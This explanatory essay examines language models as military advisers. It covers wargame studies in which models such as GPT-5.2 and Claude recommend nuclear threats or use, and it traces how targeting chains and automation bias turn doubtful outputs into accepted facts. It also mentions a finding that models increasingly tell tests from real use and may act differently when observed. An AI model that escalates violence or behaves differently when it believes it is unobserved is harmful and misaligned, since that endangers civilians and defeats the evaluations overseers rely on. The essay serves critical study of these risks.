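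Nuclear strikes were rare except in a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not adjusted with human ratings. In the neutral situation, they made up 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose none. About 7 percent of the unadjusted model's actions were nuclear, and it once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This suggests that adjusting a model with human ratings can greatly reduce violent choices, but the unadjusted model also received a shorter history of the game, which may explain some of the difference.

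Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with similar teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 80 games for each configuration. Both groups faced a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait, with 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did. The number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models.

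The result is more mixed than Payne's later summary of it, which was that models are significantly more aggressive than people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let a new AI weapon choose targets, but all three models also preferred to hold fire unless the other side fired first.

Lamparth and colleagues described the simulated players as pacifists in some games and aggressive sociopaths in others, but this made no significant difference to the outcome. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", whereas a real staff debates a plan partly to draw out objections. In another test, the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, which were, in order, to protect American troops, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these instructions. Telling a model to avoid escalation therefore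 does not guarantee restrained advice, especially if other aims come first.

### Which country, and which run

More recent studies use larger sets of questions and real countries. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, producing 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. In Elbaum and Panter's summary, a small Llama model from Meta recommended escalation far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and the models' advice was most aggressive when it was for the United States or the United Kingdom.

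A larger test in August 2026 placed the United States at the other end of the range. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They put each prompt five times to each of eight models from American and Chinese developers, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent when they advised Pakistan and 10 percent when they advised the United States, the lowest share of the nine nuclear-armed states. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and recommendations of actual use stayed below 2 percent for every model.

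The two benchmarks used different questions and tested different models, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But a staff could not apply a rule drawn from the first, such as "discount aggressive advice to Washington", to the second.

Differences in how models answer for each country may reflect real policy rather than prejudice. Pakistan's actual policy, for example, relies on the threat of early nuclear use. In a small follow-up that asked models for their reasoning, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias, because that would require a neutral standard. This becomes a practical problem when an American staff asks a model to predict North Korea's next move. The high rate of nuclear threats in answers for North Korea may reflect how the country behaves or how English-language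 writers describe it, and the benchmark cannot show which.

Models also gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because a model that picks its favourite option 80 percent of the time will pick it five times in a row in only 33 percent of cases (0.8 to the fifth power). At least four of the five runs agreed on 67 percent of the prompts. More worryingly, on 24 percent of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who sees a single answer has no way of knowing that the next run might have recommended a nuclear option.

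A model's answers to one kind of question are a poor guide to its answers to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The language a model reasons in can also affect its answers. Jensen and colleagues cite a separate study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

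### Deadlines and dramatic wording

Jensen and colleagues also tested how adding two sentences changed the models' answers. One said that the situation threatened the state's survival, and the other raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, another Chinese model. The shares for the other five models did not change significantly. This loaded wording had a smaller effect than changing the country did.

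Payne found a much larger shift when he gave models a deadline. In his simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

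Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table shows how many times each model reached a given level, calculated from the percentages Payne reports.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
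| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule raised a lesser choice to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once.

GPT-5.2 changed the most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made the model more restrained, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this restraint. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other scenario details. Testing the model only without deadlines could still have made it look much safer than it was.

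No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. Payne finds this somewhat alarming, but the rules may have contributed as much as the models did, because a player won by gaining territory and lost by giving it up. Some prompts also strongly encouraged one course of action. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again" for the rising power, and Claude cited it as a reason to attack. Payne counts such reasoning as support for the theory that rising powers seize their chances, but Claude took that reason from the scenario.

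### Correcting a leaning

Prompt wording can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, running ten simulations for each setting. With the default settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. When asked to think about de-escalation before acting, the model averaged 2.76, 57 percent lower, and no longer took any nuclear actions. A milder instruction to balance objectives against risks cut the score by 28 percent.

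They also lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, from 1 to almost zero, and this cut the score by 48 percent. The standard formula raises each word's probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two words with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1 have about 0.84 and 0.16 at 0.5. Close to zero, the model picks the likelier word almost every time.

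A low temperature therefore suppresses rare extreme answers, but it doesn't improve the model's usual answer. If the usual answer is to escalate, a low temperature makes the model escalate more consistently. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of answers.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models are premature. Their experiment shows that a model's leaning can be adjusted, at least in one small model. But they did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their goals, so they cannot say whether the milder choices were better. A staff that always asks for de-escalation could miss a real attack. Their result also means whoever writes the standing instructions for a military system influences its advice, and the commander may not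 know what those instructions say.

### From a simulated leader to a staff's adviser

In most of these studies, the model decides for a state. In a headquarters, it might summarise reports or draft three options, which several officers edit before a commander chooses. A model that picks a nuclear strike when playing a president may never mention one when summarising a logistics report. The wargames therefore cannot show how often such a system would give a commander bad advice, or whether the commander would follow it.

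The nuclear benchmark is closer to staff work because the model must recommend a course of action. But each question stands alone, and the model cannot consult documents or request more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead. The original choice between cooperating and refusing had hidden that preference. A staff that has a model compare only existing plans may likewise keep it from proposing a better one.

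The forecasts may be the most relevant part of Payne's experiment, because staffs often have to predict an opponent's move. On a scale that ran up to 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. So a leaning towards restraint can also mislead a commander, by making an enemy look less dangerous. In one game Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a strategic strike, but predicted a lesser move. A reader who saw only the prediction would have missed the warning. The opponents were other language models, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately the models would predict a foreign government's moves.

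Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A model could therefore behave better or worse in a simulation than in actual service.

The tests also may not cover the systems that militaries use. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested xAI's Grok or Nvidia's Nemotron, two of the models that Sankar named as replacements for Claude in Maven. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the exact versions they tested and call for separate evaluation of each working system, with its own instructions, documents and tools.

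The simulations show that changing the model, the country, the deadline or a few sentences can change a recommendation, sometimes across the nuclear threshold, and that repeating the question can too. This is enough to reject the assumption that a language model is neutral, but it doesn't show which way a particular military system leans. To find out, testers would need to give the system real staff tasks, repeat them with different wording and compare the results with the work of experienced officers.

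### The case for using AI in planning

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a case that mostly avoids these problems, because it depends more on scheduling than on political judgement. In the 72-hour air tasking cycle, staff fix the target list 36 hours before the missions begin, and commanders find it hard to add targets after that. A new target may require an aircraft from another mission, which then needs a replacement, and each change affects refuelling, escorts and radio frequencies. One of the two authors watched this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

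Delivery companies solve similar problems every day with software that assigns vehicles and routes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think such software could produce an allocation of aircraft in minutes, although officers would still need a few hours to review it. For Army ammunition, they expect staff could use the time saved to respond faster or examine more alternatives. A scheduling program can contain bad data, but it has no learned assumptions about whether North Korea is bluffing.

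Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give language models a smaller part. A model could draft the written instructions that accompany the daily flying orders, or remove secret details from documents that go to allied forces. An officer can check such a document against its source line by line. They don't expect AI to choose weapons or plan individual missions reliably, and they leave those tasks to experienced people. They also set aside the cycle's opening stage, which is mostly strategic planning.

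Their support depends on narrow roles for language models, trained and certified operators, continuous testing, and retraining of both the software and the people. They warn that militaries generally lack tools that can detect a failure automatically or alert an operator when an output is likely to be wrong. These conditions fit the experimental evidence well, since a narrow task leaves less room for the model's own assumptions.

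Keeping the role narrow is difficult. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also suggest using the software to advise a theatre commander on how to deter an enemy, which is far more like the wargames than like scheduling tankers. They expect leaders who see how quickly the software works to press for a smaller staff and less planning time. Officers would then lose the hours they might have spent on a second explanation for the brigade at the river.

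## How a doubtful output comes to be treated as fact

An officer will look for a second explanation only if something shows that the first is doubtful. Signs of that doubt often disappear before they reach the commander, because each step between the sensor and the briefing condenses the material and drops most of the reasons for the result.

### One vehicle, six steps

Take the vehicle that a model marked as a rocket launcher with a score of 0.87. The details below are invented. Assume testers have shown that the score is a true probability, so there is a 13 percent chance that the vehicle is something else.

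| Step | What the next reader receives | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box on the image: "Launcher, 0.87" | The haze that morning, and the model's second guess, a drilling rig |
| Fusion | One object on a map, with a phone signal and a written report attached | The phone's position was good only to 300 metres, and nobody noted how the report's author knew |
| Score | "0.96" | How much each source contributed |
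| Ranking | Third place on a list of 40 | The score |
| Summary | "Multiple sources indicate a launcher at the farm" | Who the sources were, and whether any of them saw the vehicle |
| Briefing | "Launcher at farm, confirmed" | The word "indicate" |

Maven likewise begins with models that classify objects and assign confidence scores to possible detections, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. An operator then turns a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), which draws on product demonstrations and training material. After that, the target moves across the screen through a row of columns, one for each stage of the process.

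Staff can easily mistake a detection, which concerns what something looks like, for a judgement about what it is doing. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts a case from the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish that the vehicle was a threat. The public record does not show what other evidence the commander had.

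Fusion, the combining of several sources into one picture, can reduce uncertainty, but the ICRC report notes that it can also increase it because each source has its own inaccuracies. In the example, a phone somewhere within 300 metres of the farm might belong to a neighbour, but once the software links it to the vehicle, the map shows both as one dot. A dot also looks more exact than it is. Early in the Iraq war, the coordinates that American forces often used to locate targets were accurate only to within 100 metres.

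The combined score then has to express several kinds of uncertainty in one number. Uncertainty about a vehicle's position is measured in different units from uncertainty about its speed, and neither can be added to uncertainty about what the vehicle is. The ICRC report found no generally accepted standard for conveying these uncertainties to the person who decides. The usual method of combining evidence covers only the vehicle's identity. A score of 0.87 means odds of about 6.7 to 1 that the identification is correct. If the software treats the phone signal as doubling those odds and the written report as doubling them again, the odds become about 27 to 1, and the score rises to 0.96.

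People lost track of doubt in this way long before they had such software. Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, studied special operations targeting in Iraq and found that a target became hard to question once it was on a PowerPoint slide. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, he found that the staff had more ways to build up a target than to check how well they had built it. A language model that drafts the slide speeds up this loss of doubt, and it may also write "multiple sources" where a tired analyst would have listed each one.

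The source of the evidence may remain unknown even after a strike. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the military had used AI targeting in the strikes, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. But when Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, investigated the case with The Independent, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes. If so, nobody can trace a mistake in such a strike to the model, the data or the person who introduced it.

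### Chained components

A single recommendation usually comes from several programs, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive report that Airwars made with the AI Now Institute and published in July 2026, follows such a chain through a fictional case.

An algorithm that looks for changes in satellite images flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. The military starts tracking every phone that enters the site. One of the phones sends a text message, and a program translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is away. Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program uses his calls, social media and movements to give him a risk score of 7 out of 10. The system classifies anyone with a 7 or above as a member of the enemy army.

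Because the message suggests an imminent attack, the analyst has only three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it. Command approves and sends a drone. Its software identifies large boxes and people loading them onto trucks, whom it classifies as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the boxes are probably connected with recent attacks and recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

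The story is invented, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it shows well how one error supports the next. If the translation is wrong, the boxes may be furniture, and the mistranslation has also created the emergency that leaves no time to check the translation. The risk score describes the man who registered the phone, who may not be the person carrying it. The ICRC report similarly notes that, in phone records generally, the number of calls between two phones is a measurement, but inferring a relationship from it assumes that each phone has only one user.

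In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview about the project, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, raised the concern that algorithms are "chained together, each with their own pitfalls", and feed into one another. She gave a real example from an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model mistranslated a word for a payment as a payload, which put people on a target list. Someone caught that mistake, but Khlaaf worries that people under time pressure will often not check.

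A chain of components can be much less reliable than any one of them. If detection, translation, identification and scoring were each right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A commander who hears that every component is 95 percent reliable might expect one recommendation in 20 to contain an error, when nearly one in five would. For the whole chain to reach 95 percent, each step would have to be right about 98.7 percent of the time.

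Real errors are seldom independent. The chain could be right as much as 95 percent of the time if all four programs fail on the same hard cases, such as images taken in fog, but only 80 percent of the time if they always fail on different ones. Some errors, such as a wrong estimate of a truck's speed, may also not affect the final result. The 81 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate. A staff can get a better one only by testing the whole chain together, because separate tests of each program would not show how a bad translation affects the risk score.

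### False corroboration

The traditional protection against a bad source is a second one. It works when the second source could have given a different answer.

In another illustration, 100 proposed targets are mistakes, and two reviewers each miss 10 percent of them. If they check independently, the first catches 90 and the second catches nine of the remaining ten, so one mistake gets through. But if both look up the sites in the same database, and each misses ten because ten entries are wrong, they miss the same ten. Both reviewers then approve all ten mistaken targets.

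Even partial overlap lets many errors through. If the shared database accounts for half of each reviewer's misses, those five errors get past both reviewers, and the two together miss slightly more than 5 percent. Adding a third reviewer who uses the same database barely changes the figure, because that reviewer misses the same five errors.

Software can make the same mistake when it combines sources. Suppose the written report about the launcher came from an analyst in another unit who had watched the same drone video. The report then adds no new evidence, so the software should not have doubled the odds a second time. The correct score is 0.93, which means a 7 percent chance of error, nearly twice the 4 percent implied by 0.96. The staff could not discover this from the summary, which lists only "multiple sources".

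NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows how this happens among people. Artificial Bureaucracy, again drawing on Lindsay, says that CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav procurement agency but no coordinates. They estimated its position from three outdated maps and chose a building 440 metres from the agency, which the embassy had recently moved into. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities did not include it. The target passed several reviews because each relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this circular reporting, since the supporting documents looked like several validations but repeated a single error.

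On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts. When asked specifically about collateral damage, he could not name a concern, and the strike went ahead, killing three Chinese journalists. He had only a suspicion, while the target's file was complete and looked as thorough as those for hundreds of targets that NATO had struck without incident.

A system can also seem accurate because its own output is used to check it. In the late 1960s the United States scattered some 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle supply route into South Vietnam. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The sensors could not distinguish trucks from ox carts, and the North Vietnamese triggered them with recordings of engines. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged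 46,000 trucks. According to the CIA, the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam, and reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks. In this case, another agency could compare the claims with its own estimate of the number of trucks. A modern system that assesses its own strikes and feeds the results into the next target list has the same weakness if nobody outside it checks those results.

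### Why "90 percent accurate" misleads

A single accuracy figure can hide the number a commander most needs, the share of flagged people who are fighters. That share depends on how common fighters are in the population.

Suppose 100,000 people live in an area and 1 percent of them, or 1,000, are fighters. A system flags 90 percent of the fighters and 5 percent of everyone else. That gives 900 correct flags and 4,950 false positives, so about 15 percent of the flags are correct. The supplier could honestly say that the system finds 90 percent of fighters. It could also claim 95 percent accuracy, because the system classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly, most of them civilians it doesn't flag. But a commander who takes "90 percent accurate" to mean that a flagged person is 90 percent likely to be a fighter overestimates that likelihood by a factor of about six.

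The test conditions can add to the confusion. If developers try the same system on 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it produces 900 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 95 percent of its flags are right. The system works equally well in the town, but a larger share of its flags are right in the test because fighters are 50 times as common there.

A list that is 15 percent right could still help investigators decide where to look first, because a person on it is 15 times as likely to be a fighter as someone picked at random. Suppose investigators with separate evidence then confirm 90 percent of the real fighters on the list and wrongly confirm 10 percent of the others. The confirmed list would have 810 fighters and 495 civilians, so 62 percent of the names would be right. That is much better than 15 percent, but still a terrible basis for killing people. The improvement could vanish if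 the investigators only recheck the phone records that produced the flags.

Reports about real systems seldom make clear which measure of error they use. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the baseline accuracy and reliability of these systems is 30 to 60 percent, but she did not specify the task or the measure. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Israeli intelligence officers described about one in ten of Lavender's identifications as wrong, though no outsider has audited that figure and Israel disputes the wider account. The figure refers to the share of flags that were wrong, which is different from the share of civilians who were wrongly flagged.

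Accuracy can also collapse when conditions change. The ICRC report cites a 2021 Defense One article about a US Air Force targeting program that seemed to succeed 90 percent of the time when its real rate was closer to 25 percent. The report uses this case to show that even subtle differences in how people collect data can cause failures. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, adds that a system's success rate changes as it keeps learning, so an advertised figure may be out of date. She also argues that even a confirmed low error rate would endanger thousands of civilians if software supplied targets at an unprecedented pace. The number of mistakes depends on both the error rate and how many people the system judges, and faster systems usually judge more.

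### Who sets the threshold

The 90 percent and 5 percent in the example depend on the system's confidence threshold. The next table, also an illustration, shows what could happen in the same town at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 30 | 14,850 | 6% |
| Medium | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
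| High | 700 | 300 | 990 | 41% |
| Very high | 400 | 600 | 99 | 80% |

A higher threshold protects more civilians but lets more fighters escape notice. In the fictional case, Christo is treated as an enemy because someone set the threshold at 7 instead of 8. Better data or a better model could both protect more civilians and miss fewer fighters, but with a given model, improving one worsens the other. Setting the threshold is a policy decision about acceptable harm, like the earlier choice between two models for spotting launchers among trucks.

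A demand for more targets can determine which setting the staff uses without any discussion of risk. In the illustration, the strictest setting produces 499 names. A commander who asks for 5,000 has in effect ordered the staff to use something close to the medium setting, where most of the names are wrong. People without such software face the same pressure. During the Kosovo war, General Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets, which, according to Artificial Bureaucracy, made it easy to justify almost any target's connection to the Yugoslav government.

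### What a list leaves out

Staff need short lists because no commander can consider 5,850 names or every possible plan. But a rank shows only how one item compares with the others under some formula, so even the top item may not be good enough.

Suppose a program ranks targets by multiplying each one's importance, from 1 to 10, by the probability that it has been identified correctly. A suspected launcher with an importance of 9 and a probability of 0.5 gets 4.5 points, and a supply truck with an importance of 5 and a probability of 0.8 gets 4. The launcher ranks first even though there is a 50% chance that it is something else. That order makes sense for deciding where to send a drone for another look, but an officer using the same list to decide what to bomb would see the less certain target first.

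Filtering removes context in a similar way. The ICRC report describes displays that would show only vehicles whose behaviour matches a "relevant" pattern, whereas older displays showed every vehicle in the area. A truck leaving a village at three in the morning looks much more suspicious when the display hides the 20 other trucks leaving for a market at the same hour.

With plans, the problem is the criteria for a good plan that are built into the software. A tool that ranks routes by speed could put a slower route that avoids a village in ninth place. If the screen shows only the top three, the commander will choose among three routes through the village. Similarly, a menu of artillery, drone or aircraft offers three ways to strike but no option to wait until tomorrow.

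Human staffs also give commanders few options and leave out good ones, but a commander can ask a planner what the staff rejected and why. A program may be able to provide that information too, if its designers kept the rejected plans, but it cannot list a plan it never generated. The ICRC report warns that as systems merge more steps into one output, the human role could shrink to approving or rejecting a single proposal. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) similarly argues that software that helps identify, select and nominate targets can constrain the human decision, even though its defenders say it merely assists. Its case study relies on reports of Israeli practice, so it cannot measure the strength of the effect. The commander who sees the launcher on the slide can still reject the proposal, but would need some reason to consider the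 drilling rig.

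## Why people accept wrong automated advice

An officer could find the drilling rig by looking at the drone image again. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people check a computer's answer for themselves. Many of the volunteers, who were mostly students, pilots and doctors, did not check, or checked and followed the computer anyway.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An officer who approves a strike on the rig because the slide labels it a "launcher" makes this error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, if software that marks people near a target misses a family in the farmhouse, an officer who sees no marks may not search the image for people. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because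 there is no recommendation to review.

### A simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, which compared errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment.

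In one experiment, eighty students each spent a little over an hour using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They also had to press a button at each of 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by glancing elsewhere on the screen.

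The table shows the average number of correct responses, calculated from the figures in the NASA report.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions about four times out of six, and only one student never followed any. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so general carelessness cannot explain the difference.

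In the 1999 study, students with the aid did better than those without it over all 100 events. The paper's abstract says that unaided participants outperformed those with the aid, and Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated that result as a cause for alarm about modern cockpits. Both are fair only for the events on which the aid failed. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, similarly reports that most research finds decision support improves performance overall, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

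### When a human check helps

Whether a person improves on a system depends on how often they accept its mistakes and how often they reject its correct advice. For a yes-or-no task, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, the final error rate is

final error = e × f + (1 − e) × u

Here *e* is the share of the system's advice that is wrong, *f* is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, and *u* is the share of right advice that the person rejects.

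If a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and an officer accepts half of its mistakes, those mistakes add 5 percentage points to the officer's error rate (0.10 × 0.50). If the officer also rejects 10 percent of the system's correct advice, that adds another 9 points (0.90 × 0.10). The officer is then wrong 14 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the system alone. Rejecting only 2 percent of the correct advice would lower the officer's error rate to 6.8 percent. An officer who accepts half of this system's mistakes improves on it only by rejecting less than about 5.6 percent of its correct advice.

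The simulated flights come close to that line. The aid was wrong on 12 events in 100. Students failed to correct 53 percent of those errors and mishandled 5.6 percent of the events on which the aid was right, so they erred 11.3 percent of the time, compared with the 12 percent the aid would have erred alone. Per 100 events, they corrected between five and six of the aid's mistakes and added about five of their own.

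The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a commander would not. Suppose a system nominates 100 targets and 10 are mistakes. An officer who accepts 10 percent of the mistakes and rejects 10 percent of the valid targets still makes 10 errors, but nine are valid targets sent back, perhaps for another look, and only one is a mistaken approval. An army might reasonably want such an officer even though the error rate is unchanged. It would have to measure *f* and *u* separately to identify one.

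### Effort, trust, responsibility and workload

Researchers propose several causes, and the evidence for each has gaps. One proposed cause is that advice saves effort. In an experiment on prescribing, fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when software gave them incorrect advice than when they had no software, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors. But the students in the simulated cockpit reported as much effort with the aid as without it and steered no better, so it is unclear whether the aid saved them any effort.

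Some people look at information that contradicts the advice but pay too little attention to take it in. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that commercial pilots describing their decisions after simulated flights were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A computer log showing that an officer opened the drone image therefore doesn't prove that the officer checked it, and neither does the officer's honest recollection.

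A second proposed cause is the belief that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgment. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). But they rated the aid after the flights, so some may have judged it helpful because they had followed it so often. The students also estimated that the aid gave the right instruction only about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

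It can be sensible for people to follow a machine that is usually better than they are if they have no other evidence. This does not justify following the wrong advice in the simulated cockpit, where a perfectly accurate gauge was on the same screen. A staff officer has a stronger justification for relying on a machine translation of a phone call if he doesn't know the dialect and no translator is on duty.

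Diffused responsibility had the strongest link with commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). This correlation comes from the same questionnaire, so it cannot show that the feeling came before the errors. A commander has more people to share responsibility with than a student does, since an analyst, a lawyer and a supplier may each have approved the same target.

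The evidence on workload is the most contradictory. Goddard and colleagues list workload, complex tasks and limited time among the conditions that affect automation bias. Specialists long associated automation bias with doing several things at once, such as steering while watching gauges. In a later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify. They conclude that mental load matters more than the number of tasks. However, few of the studies they reviewed reported a statistical comparison with people working without the automation, so some of the errors blamed on automation may have happened without it.

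One controlled experiment counts against the workload account. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 participants prescribe drugs with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Incorrect alerts increased omission errors by 24.5 to 33.3 percent, depending on the scenario, and led to commission errors in more than half of cases. Harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to either type of error. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors, so turning the alerts off would also have led to mistakes. Giving an officer fewer tasks may still be wise, but on this evidence it would not reliably stop them from accepting bad advice.

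### The danger of a good record

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to notice a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. The bias toward accepting its advice is reportedly strongest when it advises that a case is normal. The military equivalent would be a screen that shows no civilians near a target.

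A more accurate system can be safer even if its users catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its users accept half of its mistakes, five mistakes get through in every 100 recommendations. If engineers cut the error rate to 2 percent and users, now trusting the system, accept 90 percent of its mistakes, fewer than two get through, but users catch only one mistake in ten. If the system is then used in a city it was not trained for and its error rate returns to 10 percent, nine mistakes get through in every 100 recommendations until somebody notices.

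*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions all correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Experience helped a good deal in this study, but research on pilots has found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors.

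### Errors that outlast the system

Replacing a biased system does not immediately remove its influence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people images of dark and light cells and asked them to diagnose an invented disease by deciding which colour was more common, a task that was easy without help. A supposed AI labelled each image as positive or negative. It was right on 50 of 60 images but always wrong on one type, which had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

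The first experiment tested 169 psychology students. Those who had the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten critical images, on which the AI was wrong, against 0.69 for those without it. The second experiment, with 199 people online, added a round in which nobody received advice. In the first round, the assisted group misclassified 35 percent of the critical images and the unassisted group 6 percent. In the round without advice, the figures were 18 and 5 percent, so a little under half of the extra errors remained. The assisted group also tended to put new, evenly mixed images into the category that the AI had wrongly favoured, so they had learned something like a rule and were applying it to cases on which the AI had never advised them.

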